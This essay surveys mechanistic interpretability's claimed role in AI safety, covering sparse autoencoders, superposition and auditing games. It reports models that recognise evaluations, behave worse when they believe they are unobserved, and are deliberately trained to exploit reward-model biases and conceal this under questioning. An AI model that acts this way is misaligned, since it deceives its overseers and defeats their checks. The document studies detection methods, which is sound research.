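# The claimed role of mechanistic interpretability in aligning advanced AI

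## What interpretability was supposed to do for safety

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes, by examining its internal parts and how they interact. Much of the recent work is on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Many of the researchers took up this work because they hoped it would make advanced AI safer. Two of its best-known advocates are Chris Olah, who led interpretability research at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Since 2019 they have made claims about what this research could do for safety. These claims differ considerably in strength and are easy to confuse with one another.

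### Why look inside at all

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, but the developers of a neural network choose an architecture, a body of data and a training procedure. The procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the network's outputs score well. The mechanisms that produce those outputs result from this adjustment, and the developers don't design them. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, borrows Olah's description of such systems as "grown more than they are built".

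This makes it harder to align an AI system, meaning to get it to pursue the aims its developers intend. Training and testing both assess a model's behaviour, not the reasons behind it. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) describes half of the difficulty as ensuring that models behave well "for the right reasons", because developers need some ground for trusting a model in situations they cannot check. A model that recognises it is being tested can produce the same transcripts as one that shares its developers' aims. Asking the model is not much help either, and Amodei compares it to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists.

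Some evidence supports this worry. In January 2026, Amodei reported in *The Adolescence of Technology* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had recognised some of Anthropic's pre-release tests as tests. He also reported that a test model behaved worse after Anthropic's interpretability team altered its internals to make it believe it was not being evaluated.

Current models usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is easy to read, and Hubinger notes that it showed the misalignment of the misaligned models researchers had found by late 2025, but he does not expect that to last. If a model can use a thought without writing it down, the text will be a complete record only by chance.

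The alternative is to read the computation itself. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called an activation. A feature is a pattern in the activations, usually a direction, that represents one concept. A circuit is a group of connected features that together carry out a step of the computation. Amodei gives the example of asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The word "Dallas" triggers a Dallas feature, a circuit for "located within" leads from there to a Texas feature, and Texas together with "capital" triggers Austin. The word "Texas" appears in neither the question nor the answer, so this middle step is visible only in the model's activations.

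Two simpler tools, probes and steering vectors, will come up often. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect one property. The usual kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and classifies the property as present when the sum passes a threshold. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from activations to change a model's behaviour. They replace a layer's activation *a* with *a* + *kv*, where *v* is the direction and *k* is the strength. Anthropic once amplified Claude's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in much this way, and the resulting model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

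### Olah's four routes

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) is an early and unusually full statement of the case for interpretability. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.) Hubinger wrote it after a long exchange with Olah, who endorsed it as broadly accurate. Olah named four routes from interpretability to safety and ranked them.

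The first role proposed for interpretability was auditing. Before releasing a model, its developers would use every interpretability tool they had to find out what it had actually learnt and, if they disliked the answer, discard it and train another. Olah thought audits should ideally run throughout development, rather than only just before release, so that they caught problems early. Auditing requires reliable tools, because a tool that finds faults only occasionally can't justify releasing a model. Olah's team at OpenAI measured its progress with an auditing game. One researcher altered a network, for instance so that it labelled any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle, and a second researcher had to find the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. Hubinger cautions that the chance to retrain helps only as long as the AI is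 not actively trying to deceive the tools. This is a large exception, because deceptive models are the case people most want the tools for.

Interpretability was also supposed to make network design more deliberate. Machine-learning researchers mostly improve networks by trial and error against benchmarks. If they understood why a network worked, they could plan the next one and foresee how it might fail, as engineers do with bridges. Their understanding would have to be good enough to compete with trial and error. Olah accepted that success would speed up AI progress generally, but bet that the gain in safety would outweigh this.

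The third route was feedback during training. Developers could reward a network for how it reached an answer as well as for the answer itself. Olah and his co-authors had already warned that a network trained this way may learn only to look good in the researchers' display. The last route was "microscope AI", in which developers would train a network to predict but never let it act. People would study what it had learnt about the world and do the acting themselves. Olah doubted that such systems could compete with ones that act, and put most of his hopes in other approaches.

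All four routes assume that very strong interpretability is possible, which many others in AI safety doubted. Olah pictured a compiler running in reverse, turning a network into code that people could read. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, but it would be faithful to the network. He also theorized that models don't simply get harder to read as they improve. In his account, very simple models are easy to read, and somewhat better ones are muddled because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need. Beyond that the concepts get clearer, until at around human level they start to become alien. The evidence offered for this was thin (the image classifier InceptionV1 had turned out easier to read than the weaker AlexNet). If the theory is right, the tools begin to fail at around human level, which is also about when the danger begins to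 grow.

Hubinger's later essay is more hopeful on this point. He argues that a more capable model can get better at acting aligned in tests, but not clearly better at avoiding thoughts about the test while it acts. He therefore sees no fundamental reason why overseeing a model's internals must get harder with scale, as overseeing its behaviour does. If more capable models did develop the alien concepts Olah describes, that would be such a reason.

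### Anthropic's bet

By 2023 Olah and Amodei were at Anthropic, whose *Core views on AI safety* (2023) made interpretability part of its safety strategy. The company did not claim to know how hard alignment would be, so it planned for three scenarios.

In the optimistic scenario, existing training methods are nearly enough. Anthropic named reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's ratings of its answers, and Constitutional AI, in which it learns from a written set of principles. Interpretability then has the modest role of helping confirm that the systems are as safe as they look. In the intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is a real possibility, but enough scientific work can prevent it. Anthropic thought that improving methods like Constitutional AI would bring a lot of progress in the easier of these, and that in the "medium-hard" ones success at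 interpretability "seems like our best bet". In the pessimistic scenarios, nobody can control a system much more capable than its makers, so the task is to produce evidence strong enough to persuade the world to stop building such systems.

A very optimistic world and one of the most pessimistic can look alike from the outside, because in both a model would pass every hard test, including "honeypot" tests that deliberately tempt it to misbehave. Anthropic judged that telling the two apart was nearly impossible by other approaches, "but merely very difficult with interpretability". Most of the case for the research rests on this claim, which is more modest than some later ones.

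The same document compares the hoped-for result to a code review that would either identify unsafe parts of a model or "provide strong guarantees of safety". A guarantee would require the reviewer to have missed nothing, whereas finding one real fault is enough to show that a model is unsafe. Anthropic called the whole project "a big, risky bet" and said it would change direction if other work looked more promising.

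Two months later, in *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) described the kind of guarantee he wanted to be able to make, such as "a model will never lie". Such a guarantee has to hold in the worst case, on inputs unlike any in the model's training, whereas machine learning normally measures average performance on familiar kinds of input. Olah tentatively proposed an approach called enumerative safety, in which researchers would list all of a model's features and go through them one by one, so that they could reason about all of its behaviour at once. They would first have to solve superposition (networks seem to store more features than they have neurons, by letting features overlap) and then make the analysis work on very large models. He called the idea vague and highly speculative, with "a significant chance of not working".

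Olah also explained why he wanted to start from the smallest parts of a network instead of a question like "is it lying?". He had found that researchers who start from the question are easily fooled. For example, image networks develop detectors for dogs' heads, but the layers just before those have detectors only for snouts, fur and eyes. A probe trained on one of these earlier layers will still identify dog heads accurately, because the parts predict the whole, and the researcher then wrongly concludes that the layer already represents dog heads. This mistake may not matter much for a probe used only to raise an alarm, but it matters a great deal to anyone trying to explain what a model is doing.

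### An "MRI for AI"

In April 2025, Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* attached dates to the claims. By then, Anthropic had used sparse autoencoders to find over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few features from a large learned list. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case the features found would be about 3 per cent of the total. Researchers had also traced a small number of circuits by hand and expected there to be millions. Amodei was optimistic because progress had been fast. He wrote that a year earlier nobody could find these features or trace these circuits.

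Amodei's goal was a scan with a high probability of finding a wide range of faults, including tendencies to lie or seek power and vulnerability to jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards. An AI company would scan a model, change its training, and scan it again, much as a doctor uses an MRI to diagnose a disease, prescribes a drug, and scans again to see how the treatment is going. He expected such tests to become a key part of how Anthropic decides whether to release its most capable models.

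In a footnote, he writes that interpretability should work like a hidden exam, an independent check that the training process has not contaminated. Developers should therefore be very reluctant to train a model directly on what the scan shows, since that destroys the check's independence. Even using the results to decide what to change in training leaks a little information each time, so developers can repeat the cycle only a limited number of times, a limit that does not apply to a hospital's MRI. This makes Olah's third route of 1 November 2019, feedback on a network's reasoning during training, look much less attractive.

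The comparison with brain scans has another weakness. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recall a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found spots in the fish's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability has a similar problem, since probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights. Researchers therefore need to check what a method finds in a random network before they use its results to decide how to correct a trained one.

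Amodei said he would "bet strongly" that interpretability would become a true MRI for AI within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. He also said Anthropic had the goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The goal is presumably less ambitious than the forecast because its date is years earlier, but Amodei does not say how much less. He gives no figure for "reliably" or "most", and it is hard to see how anyone could measure "most" in a real model without a separate count of its problems.

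Amodei considered this urgent because he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, well before the scan, and he found it basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work. He described a race between interpretability and model intelligence, in which partial progress also counts, and asked rival companies and academics to put more into interpretability. He wanted governments to require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before a release, but not to require the scans themselves, because the methods were too immature for a law to specify. He also wanted export controls on chips to China, which he argued could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and they could "spend" part of that lead on getting interpretability ready. In another footnote,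 however, he was "quite skeptical" that companies even within democracies would slow down to address risk, which somewhat weakens this last proposal. He thought truly compelling evidence of danger might just make a slowdown possible, and that interpretability was the most likely source of such evidence.

Nine months later, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* discusses interpretability without giving a date. Nearby, it sets a goal for training during 2026, which is to get Claude to the point where it almost never goes against the spirit of its constitution, the document that sets out its intended values. Interpretability is now the second of four defences, alongside better training, monitoring of models in use, and coordination across industry and society, including laws. Amodei says its unique value is that someone who knows the mechanism can in principle deduce what a model would do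 in a situation nobody can test, just as opening a watch that still keeps time may reveal that it will soon break. He also reports that Anthropic had begun to use the methods to audit new models before release. In December 2026, a few weeks before the target year, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that Anthropic's team had shifted from its long-term aim of full understanding towards work likely to help safety at once or within 6 to 18 months.

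### Four claims

These texts contain at least four claims, and evidence for a weaker one may do nothing for a stronger one.

1. Interpretability helps investigators. People who are looking for a fault find it, or its cause, more easily with the tools than without them. Amodei could already cite an experiment in which several teams found a fault that colleagues had planted in a model, some of them with help from interpretability. The tools need only earn their keep beside cheaper methods.

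2. It detects most problems. This is the 2027 goal, and roughly what Olah wanted from audits. Here the misses count as much as the finds, and they include faults that nobody thought to look for.

3. It certifies safety, which is the "strong guarantees" of 2023 and Olah's model that will never lie. Finding nothing would have to mean that there is nothing to find, even on inputs that nobody has tried.

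4. It guides training. Developers would use what they see inside a model to decide how to change it, or even reward the model for it directly. The readings would then have to stay true while training pushes the model, on purpose or by accident, towards passing the inspection.

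## The argument for listing every feature, and the objections

Olah's enumerative safety is the main theoretical case for certifying a model from the inside. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, had sketched the reasoning a year earlier, with Olah as a co-author. They don't lay it out formally, but it needs four premises:

1. A model computes everything it does from its features.
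2. Researchers can find all of those features.
3. They can work out what each feature represents.
4. They can recognise the dangerous ones.

If all four are true and nothing on the list is dangerous, the model will not behave dangerously on any input.

Testing can't support a statement like that, because there are too many possible inputs. For a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of just 20 tokens, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Testers can try only a tiny share of these, and they may never think of the one that triggers a fault. But the model's weights stop changing when training ends, and the same features process every prompt, including those nobody has written yet. Elhage and colleagues therefore hoped that a full list of features would help with "unknown unknowns", the problems nobody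 knows to test for.

### Why a list of neurons is not enough

The plan would be fairly simple if each neuron, a single unit of the network, stood for one feature, because researchers could then go through the neurons. Some neurons do look like this, such as the curve detectors in the early layers of InceptionV1. Others are "polysemantic", which means they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Elhage and colleagues thought that neurons standing for a single feature were rare in language models.

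Their explanation was superposition. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* exactly perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. If directions are picked at random, the chance that two of them overlap by more than *ε* (measured by the cosine of the angle between them) is at most 2exp(−*nε*²/2). Among *N* directions there are about *N*²/2 pairs, so the expected number of such overlaps stays below one as long as *N* is less than exp(*nε*²/4). For an activation of 10,000 numbers and an overlap of at most 0.1, which is within six degrees of perpendicular, this gives about 72 billion directions.

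Packing features this way causes interference, because one active feature looks like slight activity in all the features that overlap with it. The interference is manageable if most features are rare, since few of them will be active at the same time. Elhage and colleagues showed this in a tiny network that had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When they were rare, it stored extra features at overlapping angles and used a non-linear step to filter out the interference. A similar network with 40 neurons learnt to calculate with more features than it had neurons. The researchers warned that it was "very unclear" how much of this carried over to real networks.

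If real networks do work like this, listing the neurons doesn't list the features, and nobody knows how many features there are. Simple checks also become unreliable. For example, if an investigator compares a model's activation with activations from known cases of deception, they may look alike only because unrelated features overlap.

Elhage and colleagues saw two main ways to deal with superposition. Developers could train models without it, which is easy in toy networks but would probably make a large model perform much worse. Or they could find the feature directions after training. Sparse autoencoders are a tool for finding these directions.

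### How a sparse autoencoder works

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three sparse autoencoders on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had room for about 34 million features. Each one works in the same way:

1. The encoder takes an activation *a* and calculates a strength for every feature, *f*ᵢ = ReLU(*e*ᵢ · *a* + *b*ᵢ). The autoencoder learns the weights *e*ᵢ and the offset *b*ᵢ, and ReLU turns any negative result into zero, so a feature can be fully off.
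2. The decoder has a direction *d*ᵢ for every feature. It rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions in proportion to their strengths: *â* = *c* + Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ, where *c* is another learnt offset.
3. Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce a loss, |*a* − *â*|² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ|*d*ᵢ|, averaged over a great many activations.

The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which rises with the total strength of the active features and so trains the autoencoder to represent each activation with only a few. Multiplying by the length of *d*ᵢ prevents the autoencoder from lowering the penalty by using tiny strengths and very long directions. The constant λ sets how much accuracy is traded for sparsity, so some error is built into the method.

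On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token. To find out what a feature represents, researchers look at the text that activates it most strongly, and with millions of features they need a language model to write most of the labels. They can then test a label by artificially raising or lowering the feature's activation. One of Claude's features responded to bugs in several programming languages but not to spelling mistakes in English prose. When Templeton and colleagues raised its activation on correct code, the model made up an error message. The premise that researchers can work out what a feature represents looks quite good for a feature like this.

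### What 3 per cent coverage means

Amodei's figures imply that researchers have found about 3 per cent of features, or 30 million out of perhaps a billion. The billion is a guess, and the true share is probably lower because about 65 per cent of the features in the largest dictionary were "dead", meaning that they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. That leaves roughly 12 million working features, or 1.2 per cent of a billion.

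Common concepts turn up first, so the 3 per cent (or 1 per cent) figure can't be read as the chance of catching a dangerous feature, as it could if the features found were a random sample of all the features. Templeton and colleagues looked for features for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and compared the results with how often each word occurred in text. The dictionaries nearly always included the common ones and tended to miss the rare ones. A concept had an even chance of inclusion when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working features. For the largest dictionary, that is about one occurrence in 12 million tokens, or a little rarer. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens is about 80 times rarer, and the researchers expected that a dictionary would need about a billion working features to include it.

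The odds therefore depend heavily on what the investigators are looking for. Lying is a common topic, and Templeton and colleagues did find features for it. A feature that activates only in an unusual situation, such as when a model has an opportunity to copy itself, might have almost no chance of appearing in the dictionary. Less obscure concepts can be missing too. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60 per cent of them.

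The features a sparse autoencoder finds also depend on the text it is trained on. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers, describes sparse autoencoders that lacked good features for refusing harmful requests because they were trained on the general text used to pretrain language models. Autoencoders trained on chats did have such features. Finding a dangerous feature would thus require some text in which it is active, and such text is hard to choose for a danger nobody has anticipated.

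### Objections to the premises

Larger dictionaries would find rarer features, but other problems remain, including reconstruction error. Templeton and colleagues' autoencoders left up to 35 per cent of the variance in the activations unexplained. Sharkey and colleagues give a more informative measure from GPT-4. When researchers replaced some of its activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Much of the error is predictable from the original activation, so the autoencoders seem to be leaving out something systematic, which a certificate of safety would also have to cover. A dictionary big enough to give every activation its own entry could in principle remove the error, but it would explain nothing.

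Features also change with the size of the dictionary. The smallest of the three dictionaries for Claude had one San Francisco feature, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. Researchers disagree about whether this splitting is a real problem, since a more detailed dictionary isn't wrong, but it makes it hard to say when a list is complete. A related fault, called absorption, is worse for safety. A dictionary may contain a feature that seems to stand for "begins with e" but doesn't activate on "elephant", because the feature for elephants already covers that case. The sparsity penalty encourages this because it is lower for one active feature than for two. An auditor who trusted the label would not know about the exception, and a feature labelled "deception" could have similar gaps.

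The premise that a model computes everything from its features is hard to test without a clear definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. They preferred to call a feature any property of the input to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that this was slightly circular. More than two years later, Sharkey and colleagues still had no satisfactory definition. They also point out that some models don't represent every concept as a single direction, and that a sparse autoencoder describes a network's activations but not the weights that do the computing.

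Even with a full list of features, researchers would still have to recognise which ones signal danger. A capable model is bound to have features for deception, since it needs them even to follow the plot of a novel. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying differ. Elhage and colleagues had earlier recognised this problem in a footnote, where they replace the claim that no feature for deceptive behaviour exists with the subtler claim that such features play no part in certain circuits.

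That means checking how features combine, which is a much larger job. Even 12 million features make about 72 trillion pairs. Features can also combine to represent something that has no feature of its own. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together pick out New York City. A model might similarly represent a harmful plan with features that each look harmless.

Superposition also makes the connections between features hard to read. When features overlap, some of these connections are by-products of the overlap and serve no function. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such connections a central issue in moving from explaining a model's behaviour on one example to reasoning about the model more broadly. Enumerative safety depends on that step, because its advantage over testing was that it would cover every input.

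Self-repair can mislead researchers even when they experiment on the network directly. To find out whether a part matters, they usually switch it off and see whether the output changes. Sometimes a backup part takes over and the output stays nearly the same, so the part they switched off looks unimportant. A developer who removed a dangerous circuit might find that another part could do the same job.

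These difficulties were still open in November 2026, when Barez, Wu and colleagues surveyed the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They list dead features, duplicates, splitting and absorption among the failure modes of sparse autoencoders, and add that the features found can vary with the random starting point of training. The survey also lists incompleteness as an open problem and false confidence from partial understanding as a risk. They say it is not clear that current methods are suitable or sufficient for the crucial failures that behavioural tests handle badly.

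### Giving up on certainty

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a critic of the whole programme, argued in 2023 that listing all the features was probably not feasible, and that interpretability might do harm overall by helping to make AI more capable. He later wrote that he was probably wrong about the harm and maybe wrong about listing the features. Friends of his had tried the idea behind sparse autoencoders without success, and he was surprised when it worked so well. The best answer to his original pessimism is that a method that looked hopeless improved a great deal in a short time. But it improved at finding many features, and a certificate requires finding all of them. Segerie still saw many unsolved problems.

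Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, took a more moderate position. In May 2025, shortly after Amodei's essay, he argued that neither white-box nor black-box methods were likely to give highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. He suggested a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard for high reliability. Nanda had once believed that only interpretability could realistically meet it. The usual argument for that view is that a deceptive model can fake its behaviour much more easily than its thoughts. He came to think that people who argue this way hold black-box methods to a standard that interpretability can't meet either.

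Nanda's reasons include the errors already described and some further problems. Researchers have no ground truth about what a model is computing, so they can't measure how much of it they have understood. Models also seem to contain a long tail of messy rules and special cases alongside their cleaner parts. And to show that a model has no circuit for deception, researchers would have to know how much understanding is enough, whether 90 per cent or 99.99 per cent. He was more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model *is* misaligned. He wasn't very confident in his forecast, and allowed that thousands of AI researchers might one day make breakthroughs or inspect every feature in detail.

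He still wanted the research to continue, because unreliable methods can be useful in layers. If two checks each miss 10 per cent of dangerous cases and their misses are independent, together they miss only 1 per cent. If both miss the same cases, the second check adds nothing. Interpretability could help because its mistakes may differ from those of behavioural tests, even if it makes just as many. For example, a probe that takes little compute could monitor every conversation and pass suspicious ones to a slower check that takes more. Interpretability could also improve black-box tests by changing whether a model represents its situation as a test. Defending interpretability this way means claiming that it helps investigators and giving up the claim that it can certify safety.

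### Did researchers misdiagnose superposition?

Most of these objections assume that networks are tangled. Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that they mostly aren't. In 2019 he and Olah had found a circuit in which an image model seemed to spread a car feature over unrelated dog neurons, and this example introduced many researchers to superposition. Cammarata now thinks they misread it. If the network were storing the car feature in those neurons, some later neuron should read the combination back out, and he says none does.

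He also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary architectural improvements, keeping the data and model size the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer had been easy to interpret, but in the new version 99 to 100 per cent were. When he reduced the network's capacity, its neurons covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated ones. He thinks much of what still looks polysemantic is a neuron that has expanded from what it originally detected. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

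In Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model from Alibaba, he estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. A pole is presumably the positive or negative side of a neuron's range, since neurons in such models can take either sign and may respond to different things on each side. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, and he attributes much of the difference to better tools and newer models.

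The audits are preliminary, and he says the figures depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single job. He also works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, which has an interest in networks being readable. There is also evidence on the other side. Templeton and colleagues compared random neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet with random features from a sparse autoencoder and found the neurons much harder to interpret. For 82 per cent of the features they checked, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. Weak tools may explain some of this, but settling the question would take a direct comparison on the same model.

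If Cammarata is right, the premise that researchers can find all the features holds, at least for the neurons. The model would come with a list of known length, so researchers would not need a second network, which brings reconstruction error and splits features. The premise that they can understand each item would also nearly hold. But a neuron for deception is as ambiguous as a feature for deception, and harmless neurons can combine into something harmful, just as harmless features can. Backup parts would still confound experiments. The unexplained 2 to 4 per cent of poles is also a problem for a certificate, because it leaves 20,000 to 40,000 places in every million where nobody yet knows what the model is doing.

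## Experiments on models with planted faults

Researchers have no complete list of a real model's faults to check an inspection against, so they train a fault into a model themselves. They then give the model to investigators who don't know what the fault is and count how often each tool helps the investigators find it. Olah's auditing game with image classifiers was an early version of this experiment. Researchers call a model with a planted fault a "model organism", after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people.

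### A model that plays to its graders

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, and it is probably the one Amodei cited. The planted fault concerns reward models. A reward model is a network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer, and developers use its scores to train chatbots. The predictions are imperfect, so a chatbot can learn to please the reward model instead of the people. Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to do this on purpose and to hide it:

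1. They trained the model on invented documents about a fictitious University of Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that reward models supposedly share. For example, reward models were supposed to like chocolate in recipes and film recommendations at the end of an answer.
2. They trained it to act on 47 of these biases in its answers.
3. They trained it to keep quiet about this when questioned. Concealment suited the aim, because one of the 52 biases was a strong dislike of answers that admit to flaws in the training process.

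The five biases left out of the second step help test whether the model has an aim or only a collection of habits. A model that had learnt only 47 habits would have no reason to act on the other five, but a model trying to please reward models would, because it had read about them. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, using a copy they made from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. After training on pairs of high- and low-scoring answers, their model exploited the left-out biases more often too. A version trained only to imitate high-scoring answers generalised less well, so the choice of training method matters when planting an aim.

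Four human teams investigated the original model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden aim. The result is encouraging, but it is only weak evidence about interpretability in particular. Four teams is a small sample, auditors differ in skill, and nobody can repeat the investigation once they know the answer.

The model also revealed something about reward-model biases in 1.2 per cent of samples when Marks and colleagues had it write the user's next message instead of the assistant's, and in 11.4 per cent when it continued a passage describing the assistant in the third person. In the replication, both methods failed almost completely after the concealment training. How hard the game is and how necessary white-box tools look depend heavily on how thoroughly researchers train the model to hide its fault.

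### Features or training data?

AI agents can play the same game many times because they start each run with no memory of the last. In Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), an agent with chat, interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data solved the game 13 per cent of the time. The agent tended to fixate on its first idea. Pooling the findings of many runs raised the rate to 42 per cent. Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and the data search were key to solving the game. Anthropic had developed the agent on this same game, so these rates may be somewhat inflated.

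The sparse autoencoder deserves less credit than this suggests. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out that the earlier agents succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the faulty model's own data, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained on other text. They worry that the autoencoder was acting as a complicated search engine for the documents that revealed the fault.

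Their own runs, with a new agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, show more clearly what each method contributed. Ordinary conversation revealed odd habits, such as the chocolate, but not the reason for them. Searching the pretraining text was very effective, because the agent often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once. Agents that could also search later training data did worse, because they mostly looked there. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias, and it didn't reliably improve the success rate in any set-up.

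Searching the data is a good method for a developer who has it, but it works only if the data contains a document that points to the fault. A fault that arises by itself may have no such document.

The replication gives sparse autoencoders slightly more support. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues used one trained on ordinary chats and found a feature that was active when their model exploited several quite different biases and when it read the invented documents. However, they already knew about the planted fault when they found the feature, and were unsure whether it would have helped an auditing team. In the original Llama model, the same feature mostly responded to chemistry and other technical text.

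### Turning activations into text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in ordinary sentences instead of a list of features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation *h* and writes a short text *z*. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the text and estimates the activation as *R*(*z*). The training objective is to minimise the average of |*h* − *R*(*z*)|².

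The reconstructor can learn this by ordinary regression, because the original activation is the right answer. The verbaliser has no correct text to copy, so it learns by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for texts that lead to better reconstructions. Copies of a model write nonsense when they first receive an activation in place of a word, so the researchers begin by training both copies on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the text that led up to each activation. After this stage, the reconstructions account for about 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations, whereas always guessing the average activation would account for none. After full training, they account for 60 to 80 per cent.

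The reconstruction score doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The two copies could in principle develop a private code, but the researchers found little sign of one. Paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their points or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse. False statements are a bigger problem. Given a rhyme about a man grabbing a carrot, one NLA quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. False claims tend to get the general theme right and the details wrong, and claims that recur at several neighbouring words are more often true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training.

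Auditors want to learn about the model's internal reasoning, but they have no direct way to check a verbaliser's claims about it, whereas they can check claims about the prompt by reading the prompt. The verbaliser is a whole language model and can make its own inferences, so it may describe things that the activation doesn't contain. A linear probe is much less able to do this.

In the auditing game, a typical successful run went like this:

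1. The agent chatted with the model until it showed a quirk, such as putting chocolate in a recipe.
2. It ran the NLA on activations from across that answer.
3. It found descriptions calling the behaviour an example of "known reward model biases", most often at the marker that opens the assistant's turn.
4. It reported that the model knew its habits exploited errors in reward models, which was the root cause the grader was looking for.

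Investigators found the symptom by questioning the model and the explanation by using the NLA, without searching the training data. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with an NLA and no access to training data won 12 to 15 per cent of the time. Agents without one won less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. This large relative improvement is good evidence that interpretability can help investigators. But detection is still far from reliable, because the agents with an NLA missed a fault they had been told to look for in at least 85 per cent of runs. NLAs also didn't help agents find significantly more of the individual quirks.

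The test was easier for the NLA than a real audit would be in at least one way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained it on a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned specific quirks but never reward models, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also added a clause to the grading rules to credit evidence from a model's internals, because they thought the old rules gave it too little credit.

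The verbaliser also began as a copy of the faulty model, which had been trained on the Oxford documents. The text used to train the NLA didn't include them, but some of what the verbaliser wrote may have come from its memory of them rather than from the activation. Auditors of a real model could make the same kind of copy, so the result is still a valid test of usefulness. But it is weaker evidence that the model was thinking about reward models when it added the chocolate.

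### Fifty-six models

All these results concern a single hidden aim. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested 14 hidden behaviours, from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that showed it or on documents that described it. They also used two kinds of concealment training, one that taught the model to imitate evasive answers and a tougher one that also penalised confessions. With one model for each combination, there were 56 models in total.

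The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in each experiment the researchers gave it one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tools were black-box ones. One of them, text completion, has the model continue raw text instead of chatting, which can bring out things it has learnt to hide as an assistant. The simple version of this tool didn't help, but success rose to 58.0 per cent when a second language model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the results. Similar versions of two other black-box tools reached 53.2 and 51.6 per cent.

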